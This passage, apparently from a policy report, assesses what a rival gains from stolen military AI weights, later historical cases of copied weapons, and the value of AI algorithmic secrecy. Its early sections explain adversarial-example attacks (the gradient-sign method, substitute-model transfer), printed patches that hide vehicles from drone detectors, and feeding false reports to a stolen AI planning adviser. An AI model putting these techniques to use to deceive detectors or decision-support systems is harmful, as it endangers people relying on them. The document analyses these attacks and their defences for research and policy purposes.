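The weights make this search much easier. Training adjusts the weights to lower the model's error, or loss. An attacker does the reverse. He leaves the weights alone, works out how the loss would change with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. These rates of change together form the gradient, and calculating it requires the weights. Three Google researchers, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very simple version. It moves every pixel of the image *x* by the full permitted amount ε, in whichever direction raises the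 loss *L*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

A toy example shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose a model decides whether a 10,000-pixel picture shows a tank. It multiplies each pixel's brightness (from 0 to 1) by a weight and adds the results to get a score *z*, which it converts into a probability of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). Half the weights are +0.02 and half are −0.02. One photograph of a tank scores 2, so the model puts the probability of a tank at 88 percent.

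The attacker now darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens the rest by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, but 10,000 of them lower it by 4, to −2, and the probability drops to 12 percent. In a picture of 100 pixels, the same attack would lower the score by 0.04 and barely change the probability.

Without the weights, the attacker would not know which pixels to darken. If he chose at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The score would typically move by about 0.04 (0.0004 × √10,000), and the model would still assign a probability of about 88 percent to the image being a tank.

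Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost like this simple model. Their method made one small network misread 89.4 percent of altered handwritten digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation and found that networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that attacks follow, the opposite of what it predicts. Researchers still had no agreed explanation when the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* appeared in 2023, but the attacks work whichever explanation is right.

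### With and without the weights

An attacker with white-box access holds the weights and can calculate the gradient directly, while one who can only query the model has to vary the input and watch how the output changes. An attacker without the weights can also build or download a substitute model and find adversarial examples for that. These often fool the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories.

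*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared these approaches on 5,000 photographs. An attack could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. The best substitute attacks succeeded against an ordinary model about 90 percent of the time, so an attacker hardly needed the weights.

The results were very different for models given adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model to classify them correctly. The table shows the most successful attack of each kind on two such models. Swin-L was the most robust model in the study.

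| Attack | What the attacker uses | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's weights | 44% | 26% |
| Query-only | The target's answers | 16% | 9% |
| Substitute | An ordinary model | 3% | 1% |

Stolen weights help a rival most when the developer has prepared for attacks. If it has not, the rival may do nearly as well with a model it can download for free.

Knowing how the developer trained the model also helps. One attack on Swin-L succeeded 0.5 percent of the time when researchers used an ordinary substitute model, but 8 percent of the time when the substitute, like Swin-L, had gone through adversarial training. A rival that stole the training recipe but not the weights could build such a substitute.

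A rival cannot query a drone's model in flight, so unless it has captured a drone whose computer still works, its realistic alternative to stealing the weights is usually to use a substitute model.

### Printed patterns in the field

In those experiments, the attacker edited the image file. A rival that wants to hide a tank has to alter the tank itself, and the pattern has to work after printing and across changes in distance, light and viewing angle. It can lose much of its effect under these conditions. In one experiment in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered a detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55. When the researchers printed the same patches and placed them in the real scene, the average confidence was 0.88.

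A RAND-led team got an even weaker result when it tested printed patches in the California desert. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep with and without patches in the scene, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had the weights of all four detectors they attacked, yet they found the patches "entirely ineffective". They cautioned that they had tried only a small part of the possible settings and that some of their assessments were qualitative.

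Later studies show that patches can work from lower heights. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested printed patches on car roofs in a side street, filmed by a fixed overhead camera. The patches lowered the average confidence of the detector they were designed for from 0.83 to 0.01. They also lowered the confidence of a retrained version from 0.96 to 0.38, below the usual threshold of 0.50 for reporting a car.

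In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report physical test results that they credit to an earlier study. From about 40 metres up, roof patches cut a detector's confidence to 20 to 34 percent of its normal level. From a drone at about 60 metres, confidence fell to 21 percent of normal in one test in the shade, but only to 75 percent in one in the sun. Patches laid on the ground around the car were the most effective in digital tests but did worse than roof patches in physical ones. Both 2026 papers build on earlier experiments, so their evidence may overlap.

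The drone's height and camera angle strongly affect whether a decal fools the model. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated a decal on vehicle roofs as a drone would see it. The decal fooled the model 69 percent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4 percent of the time at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, it succeeded 29 percent of the time when the camera pointed within 10 degrees of straight down and never when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical. Time of day had less effect, with success rates between 11 and 17 percent.

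The decal loses its effect as the camera gets higher because each pixel covers more of the roof. In one of the study's settings, a pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a two-metre decal was about 36 pixels across and its finer details blurred together.

The researchers then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances that corresponded to the simulated heights. It failed in all 21 photographs within that range. If the true success rate is *p* and the photographs are independent, the chance of 21 failures in a row is

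$$(1-p)^{21}$$

This equals 5 percent when *p* is 0.133, so the decal might still work up to 13 percent of the time. The photographs came from only seven poses, so the test is weaker than the calculation suggests.

A real attacker also has to use one pattern for many situations, because it cannot know exactly what picture a drone will take. When the same researchers designed a separate pattern for each of 24 simulated images, all 24 succeeded. A single printable decal meant for every vehicle and height succeeded on 42 percent of the same images. Successes with patterns made for one image are therefore weak evidence of a rival's chances.

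Camouflage that covers the whole vehicle can work from more directions. In simulations reported in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), one full-body camouflage reduced a detector's success rate from 98 to 39 percent at ground level, and from 45 percent to zero at an elevation of 60 degrees. The uncamouflaged tyres helped the detector at low angles. Results for patches worn by people are less relevant to drones, because the patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres.

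Bad weather makes detection harder even without an attack, and it doesn't necessarily protect the detector from one. Wang and colleagues tested their retrained detector under simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light. Its average confidence was 0.65 with a random patch and about 0.35 with patches designed to fool it.

None of these experiments involved a military system. As Hartnett and colleagues point out, cheap ways of hiding vehicles already exist, and a printed patch is worth using only if it works better. A stolen copy might help more with ordinary camouflage. An army could photograph its own tanks under different nets and paint schemes, run the pictures through the copy, and see which tanks it missed. This would not require the gradient or put a tank at risk.

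### Rehearsing against an AI adviser

Suppose a rival steals a language model that helps a commander's staff plan operations. The rival could give the copy false reports and see which ones it accepted as true and what it then recommended. If the copy recommended moving reserves north in 80 out of 100 trials, the rival could estimate that the real model would do the same 80 percent of the time, give or take 8 percentage points. The rival could then plant whichever report worked best.

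The closest laboratory evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against KataGo, which plays better than any human. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games by steering them into positions where KataGo blundered badly, although it did not play Go well itself. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it well enough to win without a computer's help. Practice against a copy can therefore expose a weakness that normal play does not.

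An adviser is harder to predict in war than in Go. Both Go players see the whole board, but a rival would not know which other classified reports the adviser had read, what its search tools had found, or how the staff had worded the question. Any of these could change the advice, and the commander could ignore it. The 8-point margin above covers only random variation in the answers, so it would be much too small if the rival had guessed the inputs wrongly.

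The argument that a stolen copy would help a rival defeat the system is plausible, but it rests on analogy. Nobody appears to have published a wargame in which one side held a copy of the other's AI adviser. A rival can also rehearse on the public version of a model, so a stolen copy mainly lets the rival rehearse in private and, if it came from the military network, includes the armed forces' own tuning.

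A rival could use stolen weights to fool a filter more easily than to predict a commander's adviser. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* says that the stolen weights of a bank's fraud detector could show a criminal how to get round it, and that the same is true of spam and phishing filters. An intelligence service might use a similar model to decide which intercepted messages an analyst reads first. A rival with the weights could test different wordings until the model ranked a message low. This takes far less knowledge of the other side than misleading its commander, because the model judges one message at a time.

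### Are weights like a cipher's key?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but designing a new cipher and giving it to every unit takes much longer.

One could compare an AI model's architecture to a cipher and its weights to the key. RAND considers architecture harder to keep secret than weights, which gives some support to comparing architecture to a cipher. Under this analogy, the developer would respond to a theft by retraining the model to produce new weights.

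But a stolen key does not help anyone read messages encrypted with a new one, whereas attacks on an old model often work on its replacement. In their digital tests, the *ARMOR* researchers built a patch against a car detector, then retrained the detector for each of two places, using fewer than 1,000 pictures taken there. They compared the old patch with one built from the new weights:

| Average confidence of the retrained detector | Side street | Car park, filmed by drone |
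|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Patch built from the old weights | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Patch built from the new weights | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The old patch did about three-quarters as much damage as the new one in both places. Retraining made the most practical difference in the car park, where the old patch left average confidence just above the usual 0.50 threshold and the new one pushed it below.

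Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, found a similar pattern in detectors that watch for uncrewed attack boats from the shore. He digitally added patches to pictures of the boats. Patches built from a detector's own weights hid 18 percent of the boats from one model and 23 percent from another. Patches built from a related model of a different size worked just as well, hiding 18 to 29 percent. Against a detector with a different architecture, the rate fell to between 5 and 8 percent. Each test used fewer than 40 pictures, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that an attacker needed the exact weights.

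KataGo's weakness lasted too. Its core flaw remained even in versions trained specifically to resist the attack.

Replacing stolen weights protects a system less than replacing a stolen cryptographic key. A developer that retrains the same architecture on similar data should assume that some of the rival's attacks will still work. A military system built from a public model faces a similar risk even without a theft, because anyone can develop attacks on the public model and try them on the military one.

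### Limiting the damage

Changing how the model learns can help more than retraining it. The *ARMOR* training method pastes random patches onto the cars in the training pictures and blacks out some of the backgrounds. Trained this way, the side-street detector kept an average confidence of 0.73 against the old patch and 0.62 against one built from its own weights. The strongest attack the researchers found lowered it to 0.48. Against printed patches on real cars, the detector's confidence averaged 0.75.

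This protection slightly lowered the detector's confidence in ordinary pictures, from 0.96 to 0.92. In pictures with motion blur and no patch, its confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the detector trained in the usual way, a gap that would be a serious drawback on a fast drone.

Adversarial training has a longer record. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. But white-box attacks still succeed against the most robust model in the table above about a quarter of the time.

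An armed force could also use several different models, so that one theft would expose only part of its fleet. The boat experiments suggest that the models should differ in architecture and not just in size. Shrestha and colleagues found something similar when they designed a decal against one network. The decal raised that network's failure rate by 15 percentage points compared with a plain decal, but raised another network's by only 3. That comparison rests on a single run. The armed force would also have to train, test and update each extra model.

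Combining models does not always help. Djilani and colleagues tested a system that mixed a robust model with an ordinary one. It ranked second against white-box attacks, but did worse than older defences against several attacks developed on substitute models. They suspect the ordinary model made the system vulnerable to those attacks.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on such defences through its GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) programme, which began around 2020. GARD's best-known public results are tools for measuring how well a defence works, such as the Armory test platform. It did not produce a defence that stops every attack. A later DARPA programme, SABER, aims to have a specialist team attack military AI systems in realistic conditions, which would help supply evidence missing from studies of parked cars and model vehicles.

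A second sensor can protect a system even when the rival has the camera's model. A patch that hides a boat from a camera does not hide it from radar, so a harbour's defenders can raise an alarm whenever the radar tracks something the camera has missed. A patch that made the camera label an attack boat as a harmless one would avoid this alarm, but none of Reifschneider's patches did so in 420 attempts. However, a rival could disguise the boat as a fishing vessel without the stolen weights, and this would not trigger the alarm because the camera and the radar would both detect a boat.

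One method for catching disguised boats compares the type of boat the camera reports with how the boat is moving. In simulated attacks, boats posing as pleasure craft turned and headed straight for the target at 15 to 20 knots. A check on how quickly they approached the target flagged 94 to 95 percent of them, while a check on speed alone flagged about 12 percent. Using both checks raised false alarms on 12.3 percent of real pleasure-craft approaches. The simulations used ship-tracking data in place of radar.

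The approach check comes close to meeting Kerckhoffs's principle, because it still constrains a rival that has stolen its settings. The rival would learn that a pleasure craft must approach at less than about 11 knots to avoid an alarm. It could also take an indirect course, since the check flagged only 28 of 103 boats that spiralled in at 20 knots. But any boat that stayed under the limit would need at least half an hour to cover the last six nautical miles, which would give the defenders more time to examine it by other means. Radar for this purpose is easier to install in a harbour than on a cheap one-way drone.

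## How much did stolen designs help states copy earlier weapons?

Nobody has shown publicly that a state built an AI weapon from stolen weights or designs, so the evidence on how much such a theft would help comes from older weapons. Spies, hackers and captured machines have given states the designs of atomic bombs, bombers and fighter aircraft. Researchers can usually find out what the copier received and what it still had to make, but the time saved is much harder to estimate because nobody can observe how long the same state would have taken without the theft.

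### The Soviet atomic bomb

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a package in which he tried to describe the plutonium bomb in full, with a detailed diagram (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). The Americans tested that bomb a month later. Other Soviet sources included Theodore Hall, a young physicist who feared an American monopoly. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, was reviewing a new batch of about 3,000 pages of intelligence. A physicist who joined the intelligence service after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb.

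The stolen papers let the Soviet scientists avoid an American mistake. Los Alamos had first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. But plutonium fissioned too readily on its own, so a gun design would have produced a dud. The laboratory had to develop implosion instead, in which shaped explosives squeeze a hollow ball of plutonium from all sides, and its scientists were not sure it would work until they tested it.

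The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one, but the Soviet Union still had to create an entire nuclear industry to make the plutonium. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that this took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project.

Estimates of the time saved vary. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, a saving of two or three years at most. Other historians suspect the saving was smaller, because the Soviet Union was short of uranium. If one team makes the plutonium while another designs the bomb, the total time is

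$$T = \max(T_{\text{plutonium}}, \; T_{\text{design}})$$

Suppose the plutonium takes four years and the design takes three. If stolen plans cut the design to one year, the bomb still takes four. Espionage could have saved more time than this example suggests, because the stolen reports also covered reactors, which make plutonium. But Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief in charge of the project, suspected the reports might be disinformation, and Soviet scientists repeated many of the measurements.

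### Skills that documents leave out

Documents carry explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, but not tacit knowledge, which is the skill that people and organisations have. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of the weapons and the recollections of designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing a bomb. They wrote that if all the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work, even with the old documents.

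The founders of Los Alamos had expected little need for such skills. The two sociologists recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Even later, according to Dennis, an American weapons laboratory needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good bomb designer, and the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

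Britain had more to work from than Fuchs's papers, since it had taken part in the Manhattan Project and Fuchs himself worked on the British bomb until his arrest in 1950. Yet Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and did not test one until October 1952. The delay was not all due to missing skills, because money and materials were short and American help had stopped in 1946. British engineers also worried that the American design might arm itself by accident, and they developed a somewhat different one.

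Dennis gives two further cases. China reportedly gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, which he thinks did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952 as a second American weapons laboratory, had all of Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests failed, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. Livermore's staff were trying new designs and materials, however, so this case is weaker evidence about copying.

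Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme without stopping it. Tacit knowledge can also become less important over time. Biologists once needed a technician with "golden hands" to get PCR, a method of copying DNA, to work. Manufacturers later built the skill into machines, and a laboratory now needs only someone trained to use them.

### An American bomber copied part by part

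In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, then neutral in the war with Japan, kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, flew another and kept the third whole for comparison. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built about 850.

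The Soviet Union had three complete aircraft but lacked the industry that had made them. American mills rolled aluminium to thicknesses in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills used millimetres. For each part, the engineers had to choose the nearest available thickness, then check that the aircraft would be neither too weak nor too heavy. They used Soviet engines and guns. Other factories had to learn to make unfamiliar electronics, tyres and instruments.

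Copying the American B-29 bomber probably saved the Soviet Union years, although nobody can say exactly how many. Tupolev had been working on his own heavy bomber, which the copy, the Tu-4, replaced. The gain was short-lived because jet fighters were making such bombers obsolete by the time the Tu-4 was in wide service.

### Stolen plans for a stealth fighter

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), an article in *International Security*, examines a much less successful attempt, China's effort to match the American F-22 fighter. The F-22 is hard to see on radar and can fly at supersonic speed without burning extra fuel. According to the article, Chinese hackers got into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and reached some 50 terabytes of data, including designs and blueprints of stealth fighters. China also recruited former engineers from Western aerospace organisations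 and obtained the wreck of an F-117, an older stealth aircraft lost over Serbia in 1999. China denies stealing American aircraft designs.

China put its J-20 stealth fighter into service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior. It was easier to detect from the sides and rear, and also from the front because of two small extra wings near the nose. Chinese media reported problems with its flight control software.

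China had the most trouble with the engines. It spent about $22 billion developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. The one meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and an anonymous source said in 2018 that engineers had still not found the main cause of its problems. China also had engine trouble when it copied the Su-27, an older Russian fighter it had already assembled under licence. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for the Russian ones.

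Gilli and Gilli argue that theft saved China little time or money, but their evidence is less conclusive than it appears. They put the cost of a J-20 at $100 to $120 million and that of an F-22 at $143 million. They call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but those prices imply 16 to 30 percent. Unit prices are also a poor guide to what theft saves, because stolen plans mainly replace research and because Chinese and American wages differ. As for time, the J-20 programme began in the late 1990s, and China tested the aircraft in 2010. The first reported intrusion came in 2007, too late for the stolen data to help with most of the early design work.

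James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks China gained a lot from espionage. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter* quotes him as saying that the J-20 "is more advanced than it otherwise would be" because of it. This is compatible with most of what Gilli and Gilli found. They compare the J-20 with the F-22, while Anderson compares it with the aircraft China would have built without stolen data, so the theft could have improved the J-20 and still left it behind the F-22.

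The article's evidence also stops in early 2019. China has since fitted production J-20s with domestic engines, and in December 2024 two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft were seen flying. So China's engine problems were not permanent, though it is unclear how much stolen designs helped solve them.

In all three cases, the copier took about as long as the original developer:

| Weapon | Period measured | Original | Copy |
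|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb | Start of full-scale project to first test | About 3 years | 4 years |
| B-29 and Tu-4 | Order to first flight | About 2 years | Just under 2 years |
| F-22 and J-20 | Start of programme to service | About 20 years | About 20 years |

The stolen designs may have saved the copiers much time, since each started with a weaker industry than the original developer had. But having the design was a small part of the work of copying a weapon.

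### Is copying getting harder?

Gilli and Gilli think that imitation has become harder because weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other, and *n* parts form

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Going from 300 parts to 300,000 raises the number of pairs from about 45,000 to 45 billion. Most parts of an aircraft never affect each other, so the real number of problems grows more slowly, but engineers still have to find out which ones do.

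The article argues that two things follow from this. First, a state copying a weapon needs "absorptive capacity", meaning laboratories, machine tools and skilled workers nearly as good as the originator's. Even a small manufacturing flaw, such as three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch, can spoil a stealth aircraft's protection from radar. Second, much of the necessary knowledge is tacit and spread over a whole organisation. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a newer American fighter, and any one who defected would know only a fraction of what the copying state needs.

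A state that steals a design may lack the machine tools to build from it, though it can sometimes buy them. The spy ring of John Walker, an American naval officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how to make quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The Soviet Union later bought suitable machines from a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan, in breach of Western export rules.

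A weapon's original makers can also lose the tacit knowledge needed to build it. The United States made a material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s but kept few records, and almost all the experienced staff had left by the time the country needed more. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million. Restarting F-22 production six years after it stopped would have cost an estimated $10 billion, though part of that would presumably have gone on tools and suppliers rather than on recovering lost knowledge.

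Gilli and Gilli argue that copying weapons used to be easier, citing HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship of 1906 that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, yet it matched the new type within three to five years. Its steel and chemical firms could make the armour and shells with skills they already had. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German fire was about as accurate as British fire, with 2.3 percent of shots hitting compared with 2.45 percent.

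Germany made little use of British designs. The comparison is therefore good evidence that industrial skills once transferred easily from civilian to military work, but much weaker evidence about the value of stolen plans.

The political scientist Robert Farley raised other objections in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). He wrote that *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies in a new way, while stealth depended on cutting-edge research. He thinks precision-guided weapons are a better modern comparison, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. Many states can build cruise and ballistic missiles, so whether they do depends more on policy than on difficulty. Farley also thinks that export controls and patents may have held China back, and that the legal arms trade may spread technology more effectively than hacking.

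Farley had also noted that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that being second may bring little advantage, because a small flaw can let a good radar detect a stealth aircraft. They thought stealth had spread remarkably slowly, given that a Soviet physicist had published the science behind it in 1962. The debate continued in *International Security*, where *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) included two responses and the Gillis' reply. Michael Horowitz had earlier written that copying specific technologies is not difficult, a view the Gillis' original article set out to refute.

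Farley's point about easier weapons matters a great deal for AI because military AI systems vary widely in complexity. An article in War on the Rocks applies the complexity argument to large autonomous drones, which it says need bigger and more complex software than a crewed fighter. But the V2U attack drone runs on a commercial computer module and reportedly uses a public network design, so a rival could build something similar without much of the industry that a stealth fighter requires. The Hornet appears harder to copy, since the Russian specialists who took it apart reportedly did not get its software.

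### What East Germany gained from spying

Case studies of single weapons cannot show the average value of stolen technology. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured it across East German industry, using the information that informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. Their outcome was total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of machinery and labour do not explain. In a common textbook version, output *Y* depends on capital *K* and labour *L*:

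$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here α is the weight given to capital and *A* is total factor productivity. Better technology raises *A* because the same workers and machines produce more. The two economists compared industries to see whether the gap between West and East narrowed where more information had come in.

One study of East German industrial espionage found that, without it, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Earlier versions of the study gave smaller estimates. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, reports that the productivity gap would have been 9.5 percent bigger, and that measuring output per worker gave similar results. *Fact of the Week* (2020), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, cites a figure of 10.3 percent, and a gain of 41 percent in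 electronics.

These gains still left East Germany far behind. ITIF puts West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's by the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity had been 13.3 percent lower relative to West Germany's, the ratio would have been about 4.2 (3.6 ÷ 0.867). ITIF also reports a return of more than 500 to 1 on a programme costing €11 million. That cost can hardly include the factories and engineers that used the information, so the return on the whole effort must have been lower.

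Two of the study's findings bear on the theft of AI designs. Most of the gain came from a relatively small number of high-quality pieces of information, and industries already close to the West German level gained the most. The second finding fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that a copier needs capacity of its own. The comparison could overstate how productive the espionage was, because a government may send its spies after the same industries in which it is investing heavily.

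Theft may also reduce a country's own research, if firms wait for stolen designs instead of developing new ones. This harm might appear only years later, so an earlier rise in productivity would not rule it out. The historian Kristie Macrakis argued in *Seduced by Secrets* (2008) that East Germany's dependence on stolen technology kept its industry copying others and left it behind. Her evidence comes from the history of particular programmes, so it does not measure the size of the effect.

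### Did the CIA plant faults in stolen technology?

A state can also sabotage technology before a rival steals it. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell by the French, began giving French intelligence thousands of documents about how the Soviet Union collected Western technology. France shared them with the United States. Gus Weiss, who worked on the case at the White House, later wrote that the Americans used them to feed the Soviet Union flawed computer chips, turbines and factory plans.

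The best-known part of the story, a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, is much less certain. Thomas Reed, another former White House official, claimed in a 2004 memoir that sabotaged control software had caused it. No record from the time has confirmed this. A former KGB officer from the region said the only explosion he knew of that year had an ordinary cause and that workers soon repaired the damage. Some critics also doubt that software controlled the pipeline. Vetrov's documents are well established, but the evidence for the wider sabotage programme comes largely from the accounts of former American officials, and the pipeline explosion may never have happened.

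A thief may lose time checking a stolen design even if nobody has planted a fault in it, as Soviet scientists did when they rechecked Fuchs's information. Testing an AI model for a hidden trigger is much harder than repeating a physics measurement.

### Weights, blueprints and plutonium

Stolen weights are much easier to copy than a captured B-29. Tupolev's engineers needed almost two years to produce their first copy of the bomber, and it was not exact. A computer can copy a terabyte of weights in hours and confirm that every bit is correct. Gilli and Gilli's argument mostly fails for this part of an AI system, because the thief does not need to know what any particular weight does, and the growing complexity of models therefore does little to prevent copying.

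The argument applies better to the rest of the system than to the weights. Gilli and Gilli expected states to need broad expertise and much trial and error to put AI into weapons, and the weights contain no instructions for that. A shortage of chips can also hold back a rival, much as a shortage of plutonium held back the Soviet bomb programme. If the rival has too few chips to run the model for all its forces, getting the weights sooner will not speed up deployment across them.

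An architecture or training recipe is closer to Fuchs's diagram. It can help a rival avoid failed approaches, but the rival must still do the training itself. The East German results suggest that a state with experienced AI developers would gain the most. Such a state might also need less tacit knowledge than a bomb-maker did, because public software now handles much of the skilled work of training models, just as PCR machines handle work that once required skilled technicians.

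A stolen model can also fall behind newer ones within months, whereas a bomb the Soviet Union copied would have remained a devastating weapon after years in its arsenal.

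## Does keeping an AI design secret give a lasting advantage?

A developer that keeps an AI design secret may gain only a short lead, because designs go out of date quickly. Some people think secret techniques could still put the United States years ahead of China. Others expect rivals to find the same techniques anyway, or think computing power, data and skilled people matter more.

### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

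The best-known argument for secrecy is in "Lock Down the Labs", part of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He claimed that stealing American algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. If American companies kept their secrets, he thought, their advantage could equal having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By comparison, he estimated that export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold.

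Aschenbrenner conceded that secrecy had mattered little until then. Developers had published almost everything until a couple of years earlier, so any company with enough money could build a fairly good model. But the leading companies had stopped publishing and were looking for new methods because they expected to run out of training text. He predicted that the gaps between companies, and between countries, would grow much wider over the next couple of years unless the secrets leaked.

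He also thought developers could keep such secrets, because only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. Some trading firms keep their advantage even though an employee could reveal the methods behind it in an hour's conversation. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company, unlike a trading firm, sells the public access to systems that use its methods.

A stolen insight can also improve every later model the thief trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grows about fifteenfold a year.

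### What a six-month secret is worth

Suppose algorithms become *r* times more efficient each year, and a developer keeps all its improvements from a rival for *m* months. The rival then needs *V* times as much computing power to match it:

$$V = r^{m/12}$$

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, keeping improvements secret for six months gives a developer the same advantage as having about 1.7 times the computing power. If they become six times as efficient each year, the advantage is equivalent to about 2.4 times the computing power. These figures assume that the developer hides every improvement, so hiding a single technique would usually give a smaller advantage.

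Aschenbrenner estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, building a 10-fold advantage would take two years of complete secrecy, and a 100-fold advantage would take four. He expected gains from other techniques to shorten those periods, but his claim still depends on American companies keeping their secrets for years.

A secret also adds less to a developer's lead than the time it stays secret. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year for both sides, a gap of *G* times in effective compute corresponds to a lead of

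$$12 \times \frac{\log G}{\log 15} \text{ months}$$

A 1.7-fold gap is therefore a lead of about 2.4 months. This lead is less than half as long as the six months of secrecy because the rival's computing power keeps growing.

Even if China stole every insight, it would still be behind because it has less computing power. Elbaum's estimates, given earlier, imply that the United States has five times as much. If that ratio held for the two countries' largest training runs, the same formula would put China about seven months behind with identical algorithms.

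### How fast do algorithms improve?

The threefold figure comes mainly from the early stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho and colleagues studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

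Other methods give similar results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better algorithms contributed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

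Estimates that include later training are higher. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a newsletter post from an organisation that tracks AI development, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance of between 2- and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match earlier models fell 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how it averaged the results.

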